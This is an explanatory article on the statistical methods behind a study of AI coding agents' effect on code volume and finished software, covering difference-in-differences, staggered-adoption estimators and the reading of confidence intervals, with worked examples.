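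The two groups of companies probably differed before either had AI, so the gap between them doesn't show that AI doubles output. Jellyfish nevertheless presented the gap as the incentive for adopting AI in its March press release. A speaker in Jellyfish's *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation* warned that the absolute level of pull requests per engineer varies. For example, one team might split a feature into five small pull requests that another would submit as one. If teams that work in small steps are also quicker to try new tools, adopters would submit more pull requests even if the tools had no effect.

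A two-to-one gap could arise even if the effect were much smaller. If the high-adoption companies already merged 1.79 pull requests per engineer before they had AI, the 23% gain that Chen and Stratton estimated for agents in August would raise that number to 2.2.

By July 2026 the gap had shrunk to 67%, according to Jellyfish, even though autonomous agents' share of pull requests at the top adopters had risen from 8% to 48% since February. This was probably because the groups had changed rather than because the tools had become less useful. The benchmark had grown from over 700 companies to over 1,000, and median adoption had risen from 63% to 74%. When companies with a slower pace of work move into the top group, its average falls even if every one of them is gaining from AI. Chen and Stratton's estimate for pull requests, by contrast, rose to 35.7% in the November version, as Woodruff reports.

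### Two firms and two months

Difference-in-differences removes permanent gaps between firms by comparing changes instead of levels. In this invented example, a payroll-software company adopts an agent in June and a mapping company doesn't. The figures are pull requests per engineer per week.

| Company | May | July | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll (adopts in June) | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
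| Mapping (does not adopt) | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |

The two companies differed by 1.4 in July, but most of that gap already existed in May. The payroll company's figure rose by 0.5 between May and July, but part of that rise may come from something that affected both companies, such as fewer public holidays. Subtracting the mapping company's change leaves 0.4, which is 20% of the payroll company's starting level.

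The choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted coding agents, along with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so the agents were probably not the cause. Without the second group, the change would have looked like AI making people careless. The one large effect that Awan attributed to agents was that developers' pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

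The calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the agent the payroll company would have changed as the mapping company did. That could mean changing by the same amount or by the same percentage. The mapping company gained 0.1 pull requests, which is 10% of its starting level. If the payroll company would also have gained 0.1 without the agent, the agent's effect is 0.4. If it would have gained 10%, it would have reached 2.2, and the effect is 0.3.

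The researchers have to decide whether they expect that, without adoption, firms' outcomes would grow by equal amounts or by equal percentages. Chen and Stratton state their August limit on the gain in finished work as 12% "of the baseline mean", the average before adoption. That wording suggests they estimated the effect as a number of issues, then converted it to a percentage. Re-estimating the effect with the logarithm of each outcome, which assumes equal percentage growth, would show how much this choice matters.

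### The regression

With hundreds of firms and dozens of months, a regression does all the subtraction at once. The one in Chen and Stratton's post on the Jellyfish site uses the monthly rows for each worker, with controls for worker and month. In symbols:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the outcome for worker i in month t, such as lines of code added. In the post, one outcome was the percentage of a worker's tasks completed within 10 days.
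- αᵢ is the worker effect, which captures whatever is constant about a person, including a habit of writing small pull requests.
- γₜ is the month effect, which captures whatever moves everyone's output in the same month, such as the December holidays.
- Dᵢₜ is 1 if worker i's firm has adopted AI by month t, and 0 if it hasn't.
- β is the estimated effect of adoption.
- εᵢₜ is everything else that affects the worker's output that month.

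If each of the two companies had one engineer, the regression would give a β of exactly 0.4 for the table above.

Interpreting β as the effect of adoption requires two assumptions besides parallel trends. Firms must not change their behaviour in anticipation of the tool, and one firm's adoption must not affect the firms it is compared with. The second assumption could fail among competitors. If an adopter wins customers from a non-adopter, the non-adopter has less to build, and the measured effect is too large. This is probably a small problem because the sample has several hundred firms in many lines of business.

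Because the regression includes worker effects, β describes engineers who were at the firm both before and after adoption. An engineer who joins afterward has no earlier months to compare with. If a firm uses its AI gains to hire cheaper, less experienced engineers, their output hardly affects β, although it does affect how much software the firm produces.

The number of workers is also a misleading guide to precision. Everyone at a firm shares one adoption date, so 1,000 engineers at one firm do not provide 1,000 independent tests of AI. Researchers normally account for this by clustering standard errors by firm, which allows for colleagues' outputs rising and falling together. Treating 700,000 workers at 718 firms as independent would make the margins of error far too narrow.

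### Large firms and small ones

The post's regression has one row per worker per month, so a firm with 5,000 workers gets fifty times the weight of a firm with 100. The result is close to an average over workers, which can differ widely from an average that weights each firm equally.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier path than employment at non-adopters had. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Such firms employ so few people that the effect did not show up in economy-wide employment, and it could easily be hidden in an average over workers too.

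Differences in firm size can also undermine parallel trends. The Danish adopters were larger than the non-adopters, and large firms may grow at a different rate from small ones whether or not they use AI. Worker effects don't correct for this, because they remove differences in level but not in growth. Bonin and colleagues therefore compared each firm's employment with the path it was already on, and tested whether adopters fell further behind their paths than non-adopters did. Another remedy is to replace γₜ with a separate month effect for each size group, so that the regression compares a firm of 200 people only with others of similar size.

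Researchers also need to put firm totals, such as the number of issues a company resolves in a month, on a common scale. Otherwise a bad month at one very large firm can outweigh the results of a hundred small ones. Dividing by the firm's headcount before adoption works well, and is less risky than dividing by its current headcount, which changes when the firm hires, cuts jobs or connects another department to Jellyfish.

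In the August version, Chen and Stratton compare a 30% "individual-level" gain in code with the change in "firm-level" output. If the first estimate weights firms by their number of workers and the second doesn't, part of the gap between them could come from the weights. For example, large firms might gain a lot of code from agents and small firms only a little, while both turn all of it into finished software. Averaging code over workers and finished software over firms would then show a gap that no individual firm has. Estimating both outcomes with the same weights would show whether the weighting explains any of the gap.

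### When an early adopter serves as the comparison

The regression has another weakness when firms adopt at different times. It estimates a single β for all adopters and all months after adoption, but a tool's effect may grow as engineers learn to use it. For example, suppose that without AI, three hypothetical firms would each write 5,000 lines of code in period 1, 5,100 in period 2 and 5,200 in period 3. AI adds 500 lines in a firm's first period of use and 1,500 in its second. Firm A adopts in period 2, firm B adopts in period 3, and firm C never adopts.

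| Firm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (adopts in period 2) | 5,000 | 5,600 | 6,700 |
| B (adopts in period 3) | 5,000 | 5,100 | 5,700 |
| C (never adopts) | 5,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 |

In period 2, A's output rises by 600 lines, while B's and C's each rise by 100. The difference is 500, the true effect. In period 3, B's output rises by 600 and C's by 100, so the difference is again 500.

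But the regression also compares B with A in period 3. Although both firms use AI by then, A's status hasn't changed since period 2, so the regression uses A as the baseline for B. A's output rises by 1,100 lines in period 3, including 1,000 from the growing effect of its AI tool. B's output rises by 600 lines, which is 500 fewer than A's. This comparison makes AI look harmful, even though AI helps both firms in every period they use it.

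If the effect had stayed at 500 lines, A's output would have risen by only 100 in period 3, and comparing B with A would have given the right answer. So an early adopter is a bad comparison firm when the effect of adoption on its output is still changing.

The regression gives a β of 500 when fitted to all nine numbers in the table. The three true effects are 500 and 1,500 for A and 500 for B, which average 833. A's gain of 1,500 does not affect the result because the regression adds it when comparing A with C and subtracts it when comparing B with A, and here the two cancel.

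In the firms Chen and Stratton study, the effect probably grows over time, because more engineers take up a tool and the models behind it improve. A plain regression would therefore tend to understate the gain in code. If the effect faded instead, the regression would tend to overstate the gain. For example, if A's effect had dropped from 500 lines to zero in period 3, comparing B with A would have given 1,000 lines, twice B's true effect.

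This could matter for the pass-through. Finished work might jump when a firm adopts an agent and then fall back as a queue builds up in review, while the gain in code keeps growing. A plain regression would then understate the gain in code and overstate the gain in finished work, so it would understate the gap between them.

### Estimators that leave out the bad comparisons

Economists have developed several methods that compare adopters only with firms that don't have the tool. All of these methods give the right answers for firms A, B and C, but they work differently.

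Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group of firms that adopts in the same period, and for each period after that. ATT(g, t) is the average effect in period t on firms that adopted in period g. (ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated".)

ATT(g, t) = change in group g's average outcome from period g − 1 to period t, minus the same change among firms that have not adopted by period t

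By period 3, firm A's output has risen from 5,000 lines to 6,700, an increase of 1,700. Output at C, the only firm still without AI, has risen by 200. The difference is 1,500, which is the correct answer for A in period 3. The same calculation gives 500 for each of the other two cases. Researchers can then average all three, which gives 833, or average by length of use, which gives 500 for the first period of use and 1,500 for the second.

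Sun and Abraham (2021), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, do this with a regression. They replace the single β with a separate coefficient for each adoption group in each period before and after adoption. Firms that never adopt are the comparison group. If every firm eventually adopts, the last group to adopt is the comparison group instead, and the researchers drop the periods after it adopts. They then average the coefficients, weighting each by the size of its adoption group.

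Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2024), in *Revisiting Event-Study Designs*, estimate the firm and month effects using only firms and months without AI, then use them to predict what adopters would have produced without the tool. For A, the predictions are 5,100 lines in period 2 and 5,200 in period 3. Subtracting them from A's actual output gives estimated effects of 500 and 1,500 lines.

On real data the methods can disagree, partly because they use different baselines. In its usual form, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method measures changes from only the last period before adoption. If a firm's recorded adoption date is a few months late, that period may already include the tool's full effect, and the method could find no gain. The method of Borusyak and colleagues averages over all the months before adoption, so a few mislabeled months distort its estimate less. But it requires parallel trends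 to hold over the entire history, which here goes back to 2021 and includes a hiring boom and a wave of layoffs in the software industry.

Chen and Stratton's post uses the plain regression, with a single on/off variable for adoption. They describe the August design as staggered difference-in-differences, a name economists use for both the plain regression and the newer methods, so anyone comparing this study's estimates with others should check the estimator as well as the version. Running both kinds of method on the same data is a good test of whether early adopters are distorting the plain estimate. They probably would be if, for example, the plain regression gave 20% for lines of code and the newer methods gave 30%.

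These methods remove bad comparisons between adopters, but they all still require some version of parallel trends, so they don't help if adopters were on a different trend from other firms.

### Is the timing of adoption close to random?

Chen and Stratton defend the parallel trends assumption by arguing that differences in how long firms spend on procurement approvals and pilots are "plausibly orthogonal" (unrelated) to how the firms are growing. If they are right, a firm that adopts late because of a slow legal department shows what an earlier adopter would have done without the tool.

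This is a reasonable argument for comparing early adopters with later ones. It doesn't cover firms that never adopt, since many of them never started the process, perhaps because they couldn't afford new tools or their customers wouldn't allow them. Using only later adopters as the comparison group would fit the argument better, and the resulting estimate should be close to the main one if never-adopters are also a suitable comparison.

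The argument also covers only how long approval takes, but the adoption date depends on when a firm starts looking too. A company planning a large new product has a reason to start early. Slow approval may also be related to growth. Banks and hospital-software companies usually have stricter security reviews than online retailers, and their engineering teams may have been growing at a different pace throughout.

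A stronger design would use a source of delay that the firm doesn't control. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) does this for GitHub Copilot. It uses GitHub's administrative records of when each customer's contract came up for review to compare firms with earlier and later reviews. The paper first estimates how much the timing of the review affects Copilot adoption, and then how much it affects employment, measured with the same Revelio Labs data that Chen and Stratton use. The timing of a contract review is less likely to reflect a firm's plans than the timing of a purchase.

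Jellyfish's records contain nothing as clean, but Chen and Stratton could still test their argument by checking whether a firm's growth in commits and headcount during 2021 and 2022 predicts when it later adopted an agent. If fast-growing firms consistently adopted first, approval times could not be the main reason firms adopted at different times. Chen and Stratton could also ask a sample of firms when each first requested the tool, then compare only firms that made the request in the same quarter.

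### What else changes when a firm adopts AI

Firms usually make other changes when they buy AI tools. A new head of engineering may arrive, buy Claude Code, reorganize the teams and set higher targets, all in the same quarter. The regression's estimate of the tool's effect would then include the effects of the other changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, for instance, is a 2026 study of one company's "2x mandate". When a company pushes for more output while adopting AI, the effect of the push is hard to separate from the effect of the tool.

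Some of these changes threaten the August findings more than others. A general push for output or a round of hiring should raise both code and finished work, which would inflate both estimates but would not by itself create a large gap between them. To create the gap, a change would have to add code without closing many issues. Rebuilding an old product from scratch could do that, because engineers write a lot of code before they finish anything. A reorganization that slowed delivery just as the firm adopted the agent could too.

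Hiring is fairly easy to check, since headcounts show whether the workforce grew around the adoption date. New managers and new products are harder to find in the records. The personnel data might show when a senior engineering manager joined, and the text of Jira issues might show a burst of work on a new product. Dropping firms that had either change in the three months around adoption would give some idea of how much these changes affect the results.

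An estimate of what adoption does to a firm should include the effects of changes the firm makes because of the tool. For example, one interviewed engineer's company introduced a senior-approval rule after its AI-related outages. The rule slows reviews down, but the company would not have needed it without AI. Only an estimate of what the tool could do under better management should exclude that slowdown.

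### What trends before adoption can reveal

Researchers usually test parallel trends with an event study, which replaces the single β with one coefficient for each month relative to adoption. They set the coefficient for the month just before adoption to zero and plot them all. If the coefficients for the earlier months are close to zero, adopters and comparison firms followed similar trends before adoption.

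An upward drift in output in the months before adoption could mean that growing firms are more likely to buy AI, or that some adoption dates are recorded too late. A dip just before adoption could also mislead. Firms might buy an agent because a project has fallen behind, and output might have recovered anyway once the difficult part was over. The plot would then show a gain after adoption that was really a return to normal.

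Flat trends before adoption can't rule out another change that began in the adoption month, such as a new manager's reorganization. The trends may also look flat only because the estimates are too noisy to show a drift.

A slow drift can greatly distort the estimated effect of AI. If adopters' finished work would have grown one percentage point a month faster than other firms' without AI, the gap would widen by five points between the sixth month before adoption and the last month before it. A drift of that size could easily go unnoticed, because estimates for single months are usually noisier than the overall August estimate for finished work, which was too imprecise to distinguish a gain of almost 12% from zero. If the drift continued, it would add an average of 6.5 points to the estimates for the first 12 months after adoption, almost half of the 13.7% gain in resolved issues in the November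 version.

Working out how large a drift would overturn a result is therefore more informative than checking whether the plot looks flat. With a drift of one point a month, the 30% gain in lines of code would shrink but not disappear, while the borderline gain in finished work would probably no longer be distinguishable from zero.

If firms turned to agents because their delivery was slowing, an estimate close to zero could hide a real gain, since the agents may have stopped the decline. The event-study plot for finished work is therefore as important to the August conclusion as the plot for code.

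### Firms that already had an assistant

If a firm already had an assistant when it adopted an agent, its data from before the agent include the assistant's effect. The simplest solution is to include two on/off variables in the regression, one for each kind of tool. The coefficient on the agent variable then measures what the agent added.

That works if the assistant's effect is constant. If the effect grows over time, some of that growth can be included in the estimate of the agent's effect. For example, an assistant might raise a firm's code output by 5% in its first year and 12% in its second, and the firm might adopt an agent at the start of the second year. If the firm is compared with firms that have no AI, the extra seven points would be attributed to the agent. Comparing it with firms that bought an assistant at the same time, but no agent, avoids this error because their output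 would have grown by the same seven points.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, deal with a similar problem in open-source projects. They use a staggered design with matched controls, pairing projects that adopted agents with similar projects that didn't. They also separate the adopters by whether they had used AI tools before. Chen and Stratton could make the same split, but the firms that went straight to an agent might be few and unusual in other ways, such as being newer.

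The estimates for assistants have the reverse problem. If a firm bought Copilot in 2023 and an agent in 2025, its outcomes after it adopted the agent reflect both tools. The safest solution is to end the firm's data in the assistant analysis the month before it adopts the agent. This discards the most recent months, but assistants have been available long enough that plenty of earlier months remain.

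### Running out of comparison firms

The methods that avoid bad comparisons need firms that haven't adopted yet, and fewer such firms remain each month. If we remove firm C from the example, the plain regression gives equal weight to the comparison that yields 500 and the one that yields minus 500, so its β is zero, even though AI raised output every time a firm used it. The newer methods still correctly estimate that A gained 500 lines in period 2. But they can't measure A's gain of 1,500 in period 3, because no firm is left without AI.

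In a sample of several hundred firms, the decline is gradual. The estimates for recent months depend on a shrinking and increasingly atypical group of firms. A company that still has no agent in mid-2026 may work for clients who forbid AI, or may be short of money. It may also have an agent that Jellyfish doesn't track for the study. The procurement argument is weakest here, because legal review probably isn't the only reason a firm is two years behind the others.

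This affects agents more than assistants. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, so even the earliest adopters had used it for little more than a year when the August data ended. The estimate of an agent's long-run effect therefore depends on comparing a small group of early adopters with a small group of holdouts.

Comparison firms were presumably scarcest in the five months that the November version adds. To show how serious this shortage is, Chen and Stratton could report the number of firms without an agent in each month and repeat the estimates without the months in which fewer than, say, 50 such firms remained. If the larger November estimates came mainly from those months, they would be weaker evidence than the August ones, despite the additional data.

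## Estimating the change in code written

Each of Chen and Stratton's three measures of code (lines added, commits and pull requests) can rise without any increase in useful work. But the measures have different weaknesses, so a rise in all three is harder to explain away than a rise in one.

### What the three measures count

The number of lines added is the most detailed measure of volume, but also the easiest of the three to inflate. Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, counts a changed line as one line deleted and one line added, so a tool that reformats a 2,000-line file can add 2,000 lines without changing what the program does. Engineers also commit automatically generated files, such as a list of the exact version of every outside library a program uses. Copying a whole library into the codebase can add tens of thousands of lines.

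The measure also ignores deletions, so an engineer who replaces 400 lines of tangled code with 100 clear ones is counted as adding 100 lines. AI tools seem to add more code than they remove. According to Platform Engineering (2026), the 18% increase in pull request size that Jellyfish found with heavier AI use came mainly from additions, while the number of files changed stayed about the same. The extra lines could be thorough tests or new functions that repeat what existing ones do. To help tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues measured duplicated code, complexity and automatic warnings about likely mistakes, as well as lines and commits.

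Each commit counts once, whether it contains one line or 50,000, so large generated files barely affect this measure. It does depend on how often people commit. An engineer can split the same 150 lines into two commits or ten, and can tell an agent to commit after every step. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that "people could make a huge number of commits quickly", according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study's August version.

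Pull requests are the closest of the three to finished work, because the author thinks the code is ready for someone else to read. But engineers can split one piece of work into several requests. A company worried about slow reviews might ask for smaller requests in the same month it buys an agent, and the count would rise even if the amount of code didn't. Chen and Stratton also describe pull requests as submissions for review, so a rejected one presumably counts as much as an accepted one. Savelieva avoided that problem at Microsoft by counting only merged pull requests, but warned that even a merged request is not the same as the value it delivers.

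*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* looked for engineers splitting their work into smaller pull requests at a company where they had an obvious reason to, because in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Among the 802 developers studied, the added requests became larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes rather than routine changes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. This is only one company, but if splitting wasn't the main explanation there, it probably isn't at firms without such a target.

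### The August estimates

These are the estimates that Chen and Stratton report in the August version:

| Measure | Effect of AI coding assistants | Effect of AI coding agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |

The other four estimates are statistically significant. For agents, the three measures rose by similar amounts, which is some evidence that changes in habits don't explain the results. If engineers had mainly split their work into smaller requests, pull requests would have risen faster than lines, but lines rose slightly faster. The amount of code per pull request therefore rose by about 6% (1.30 / 1.23). Consistent with this small change, Pipeline Mag reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in pull request size.

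Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports a larger figure, 18%, but that figure reflects how heavily companies use AI, not what changes when a firm adopts a tool.

### From lines to a percentage

For lines of code, the regression gives the effect of adoption as a number of lines per worker per month. In the August version, that number is 1,494 for agents, or about 70 lines per working day. The baseline mean is 5,017 lines a month. Dividing one by the other gives the percentage:

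1,494 ÷ 5,017 = 0.298, or 29.8%

The estimate is the percentage change in the average, not the average of each worker's percentage change, so people who already write a lot of code have the most influence on it. Suppose one engineer writes 9,000 lines a month and another writes 1,000. After their firm adopts an agent, the first engineer's output rises 33% to 12,000 lines, while the second's stays the same. Their average rises 30%, from 5,000 lines to 6,500.

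The percentage also depends on using the period before adoption as the baseline. If workers would have written 20% more code by 2026 even without agents, the baseline would be about 6,020 lines a month, and the extra 1,494 lines would be a 25% gain. The number of extra lines is the same in both calculations, which makes it useful to consider alongside the percentage.

The baseline of 5,017 lines a month is about 240 per working day, which is a lot for a group that probably includes product managers and designers. Generated and copied files probably account for some of it, and they can make an average very unstable. If one worker in a group of 1,000 commits 1.5 million lines of copied code, the group's average for that month rises by 1,500 lines, slightly more than the estimated effect of agents.

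Engineers commit huge files with or without AI, so these files mostly make the estimate noisier. They would bias it upward if agents made them more common. Researchers often cap extreme values, for example by replacing every monthly total above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. But an engineer who runs several agents at once may produce a huge amount of new code, and a cap would hide part of that gain. Estimating the effect with and without the cap would show how much the cap matters. Leaving out generated files would be better, but someone would have to identify them across hundreds of codebases.

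Extreme values might explain some of the 30% rise in lines, but they can't explain the 23% rise in pull requests, because even a huge file is submitted in a single request. The pull request estimate is therefore a partial check on the estimate for lines.

### What "not significant" means for assistants

An estimate is statistically significant, at the usual 5% level, if an estimate that far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true effect was zero. A confidence interval gives more information, because it shows the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Researchers usually calculate a 95% interval as follows:

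estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. If researchers repeated the study many times with new samples and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. An estimate is significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero.

If Chen and Stratton used the usual significance level, we can use this to estimate roughly how uncertain the August results for assistants are. The 12% estimate for lines is not significant, so its confidence interval includes zero. The interval is symmetric around 12%, so it also reaches at least 24%. The data are therefore compatible both with assistants having no effect on lines and with their raising lines by 24%. For pull requests, the interval runs from zero or below to at least 10%. The 9% estimate for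 commits is significant, so its whole interval lies between zero and 18%.

The 9% estimate for commits is significant and the 12% estimate for lines is not, probably because lines vary more from month to month, partly due to the huge files. With invented standard errors of 7 percentage points for lines and 4 for commits, the 95% confidence intervals would be −2% to 26% for lines and 1% to 17% for commits.

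The August estimates are not statistically significant, but all three are positive, and a gain of 5% to 10% in the amount of code would fit all of them. The results therefore don't show that assistants had no effect.

The significant result for commits is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is one of three measures tested. If assistants had no effect and the measures were independent, there would be a 14% chance that at least one result was significant (1 − 0.95³). The true chance is probably lower, because people who write more lines usually make more commits too. Commits are also the measure that depends most on how often people save. Assistants probably did lead engineers to write a little more code, but the evidence is weak.

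A statistically significant estimate can still be very imprecise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), an early experiment with GitHub Copilot, developers with the tool finished a programming task 55.8% faster than those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%. The experiment gave good evidence that Copilot helped with that task but left the size of the benefit very uncertain.

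The estimates for lines of code also don't establish that agents add more than assistants. One is significant and the other isn't, but the difference between them, 18 percentage points, needs its own test. If the standard errors were 7 points for assistants and 10 for agents, and the errors were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 42 points, so the difference would not be significant. Chen and Stratton could test this directly. Agents probably do add more code, since they are ahead by 11 to 18 points on all three measures, but the measures come from the same engineers, so they aren't independent evidence.

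### Why the November estimates are larger

In the November version, according to Woodruff, agents increased lines of code by an estimated 44% and pull requests by an estimated 35.7%. Dividing 1.44 by 1.357 gives about 6% more code per pull request, as in August. The increase in code therefore came with more pull requests of about the same size, and a few enormous files are unlikely to have caused it.

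The increase has at least four possible causes: the five extra months of data, the different set of firms, newer agents, and wider use of agents within firms. The data and the firms did change between versions, but that doesn't show how much either contributed. Newer agents and wider use are conjectures, and Woodruff doesn't report an explanation from Chen and Stratton. Wider use has indirect support, because Chen and Stratton suggest in their August paper that engineers who don't use the tool dilute the estimates. If so, the estimates should rise as more of those engineers start using it.

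The change in firms probably explains little of the rise by itself. Suppose that 400 of the 718 firms in the August sample had adopted agents, that each counted equally, and that the 63 firms lost since then were all adopters. Their departure alone could have raised the average effect on lines from 30% to 44% only if agents had reduced the amount of code at those firms by 45%. The change could matter more if many other firms also left and new ones replaced them.

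A change in the sample could also raise the percentage by lowering the baseline mean. But for the same 1,494 extra lines to equal 44%, the baseline would have to fall from 5,017 lines to about 3,400. A drop of about a third is unlikely when the number of firms fell by only 9%.

The extra months could explain the increase only if the effect was much larger in those months than before. Suppose the adopters had used agents for an average of eight months by March 2026, with an average effect of 30%. Five more months would raise the average to 44% only if the effect in those months was about 66%. For the effect to have more than doubled, the agents must have improved, more engineers must have used them, or people must have learned to use them better.

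Usage of OpenAI's Codex suggests that such a change is plausible. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long the tasks given to Codex would take an experienced person. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. This is only indirect evidence, because Codex is not one of the tracked tools and many of its users are not engineers. It also doesn't show whether people submitted longer tasks because the agents improved or because they became more willing to delegate.

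Chen and Stratton could separate the effect of newer agents from that of wider use by looking at firms where nearly all engineers already used an agent by March 2026. Use could not spread much further at those firms, so another jump in code over the summer would suggest better agents or more skilled use. The timing of increases would also help, because a new model reaches all of a tool's customers at about the same time and should raise output at many firms within a month or two of release. Wider use would raise output more gradually and at different times in different firms.

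## Estimating the change in finished software

Chen and Stratton use the numbers of Jira issues and epics that a firm resolves as proxies for the software it ships, because although Git records every line of code, no system records when a customer can do something new.

### What a resolved issue counts

A resolved issue is a better sign of finished work than a pull request, because someone usually described the work before anyone wrote the code. According to Chen and Stratton, firms resolve an issue only after deployment, so the work should also have passed review and testing.

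In practice this depends on the team. Jira lets teams define their own steps, so one team may resolve an issue when the engineer merges the pull request, while another waits until a product manager has tried the new feature. Teams also close issues without doing the work, for example because two customers asked for the same thing. A team that closes 300 old requests this way in an afternoon would appear to have had a very productive month, unless the researchers exclude issues closed without work.

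Lasting differences between teams cause little bias because the regression compares each firm with itself. Habits that change when a firm adopts an agent are a bigger problem, and they could bias the count in either direction. An agent connected to Jira might split one task into five and open and close an issue for each, which would add four resolved issues but no software. On the other hand, an engineer can have an agent fix a misspelt menu item in less time than it takes to file an issue, and if no one files one, the fix isn't counted.

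Unrecorded work should be fairly easy to detect, because many teams put the Jira issue number in the pull request title. If the share of pull requests without a number rose after adoption, the count of resolved issues would understate the gain.

Epics avoid some of these problems. Splitting a task into five issues doesn't change the number of epics, and a whole project is closer to what customers would recognize as new software. But epics are much rarer than issues, so estimates based on them are likely to be noisier. The number of completed epics also responds slowly to adoption. If a firm starts a six-month project in January and adopts an agent in May, engineers will have done most of the work on that epic without the agent. Agents might also encourage firms to plan bigger projects, in which case the number of completed epics could fall while the amount of software rose.

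Neither count measures how quickly engineers finish a given task. In their post on the Jellyfish site, Chen and Stratton measured productivity as the share of a worker's monthly tasks completed within 10 days. They found that interactive AI tools raised this share more for tasks that mainly involve coding than for other tasks. The share can rise even if the number of issues resolved stays the same. For example, an engineer who works on two issues at a time and takes 14 days on each finishes four in 28 days. If the engineer instead works on one at a time and takes seven days on each, the total is still four, but all are completed within 10 days.

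So a firm's engineers can work faster without increasing its output, at least for a while. Customers may still benefit, because each feature reaches them sooner after an engineer starts it.

### The August estimate and its ceiling

In the August version, firms that adopted agents resolved about 0.12 more issues per worker per month, but the increase was not statistically significant. The estimate for epics was also small, positive and not significant, as were the estimates for both measures after firms adopted assistants. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out a gain in output of more than 12% of the baseline mean.

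The size of a 0.12-issue gain depends on how many issues people normally resolve. The August data contain about 94 Jira issues per worker. If the average worker appears in the data for half of the 63 months, that is about three a month, and 0.12 more is a gain of roughly 4%. If the 12% limit is the top of a 95% confidence interval, the interval extends about eight points on either side of the estimate, from −4% to 12%.

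With an interval that wide, the study could easily have missed a useful gain. A study with this margin of error would fail to find a significant effect about three times in ten if agents truly raised finished work by 10%, and about three times in four if they raised it by 5%.

The ceiling is still informative when set against the gain in code. Dividing the largest gain in resolved issues that the data allow by the gain in lines gives the largest pass-through:

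12% ÷ 30% = 0.40, or 40%

At most about two-fifths of the gain in code carried through to finished software. The rough point estimate, a 4% increase in finished software, implies a pass-through of 13%. Chen and Stratton rightly conclude that output does not grow one-for-one with coding productivity.

The 40% limit is uncertain because it treats the 30% gain in lines as exact. If the true gain were 20%, the limit would be 60%. The limit also depends on how code is measured. It is 52% if based on the 23% rise in pull requests, which huge generated files hardly affect. On any of these figures, a large part of the extra code did not lead to more resolved issues.

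Several October headlines went further than this. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) made the same overstatement as WinFuture's headline. On the French site Developpez.com, the summary of *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* ("AI coding agents produce more code") adds that slower human review "entirely" cancels the time saved in writing the first draft. That would require the gain in finished work to be zero, but the August data can't rule out a gain of 10%. At a firm that resolves 500 issues a month, that would be 50 more issues every month, which its customers might well notice.

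The text under the headlines was often more accurate. Slashdot quotes an Ars Technica report that the number of resolved issues and epics "did not change in a statistically significant way". The same report quotes Chen and Stratton as finding "little evidence that firms increase software output", which is a fair summary of an interval from −4% to 12%. Pipeline Mag's summary says that agents raise code output "without raising finished work", but the article correctly says that firms finished "no measurably more work".

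### The November estimate

In the November version, according to Woodruff, resolved issues rose by 13.7% after firms adopted agents, a result Chen and Stratton call borderline. Assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues. With agents, lines of code rose by 44%, so the pass-through is 31% (13.7/44), or 38% if we use the 35.7% gain in pull requests instead.

The amount of software reaching customers rose by 13.7%, which Woodruff undersells as "only a tiny bit higher". The gain is small only compared with the gain in code. For a team of 50 engineers, it would be like adding almost seven people working at the team's old rate.

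If 13.7% is just at the edge of significance at the 5% level, the estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 27%. The table compares the two versions. Its figures for the August estimate and the November upper limit are approximate.

| Version | Gain in lines of code | Gain in resolved issues | Pass-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August, estimate | 30% | about 4% | 13% |
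| August, upper limit | 30% | 12% | 40% |
| November, estimate | 44% | 13.7% | 31% |
| November, upper limit | 44% | about 27% | 62% |

The November estimate of the gain in finished work is above the August ceiling, but the November pass-through is below the August ceiling for pass-through. In that sense the main finding still holds after the revision, since most of the gain in code didn't appear as finished software. The revised estimate no longer supports the impression that finished work hardly changed.

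Chance could account for some of the difference between 4% and 13.7%. The two intervals overlap from 0% to 12%, so a true gain of, say, 8% would be compatible with both versions. But the versions share most of their firms and months, so they should differ less by chance than two separate studies would.

The five new months could explain the rest if agents had a much larger effect in them. Suppose again that adopters had used agents for an average of eight months by March 2026. If the average gain in resolved issues over those months was 4%, the gain over the next five would have to be about 29% to bring the overall average up to 13.7%. If the earlier gain was 12%, at the top of the August interval, the later gain would need to be only about 16%. The smaller jump is much more plausible, so the most likely explanation may be that the August estimate was somewhat too low and the effect then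 grew.

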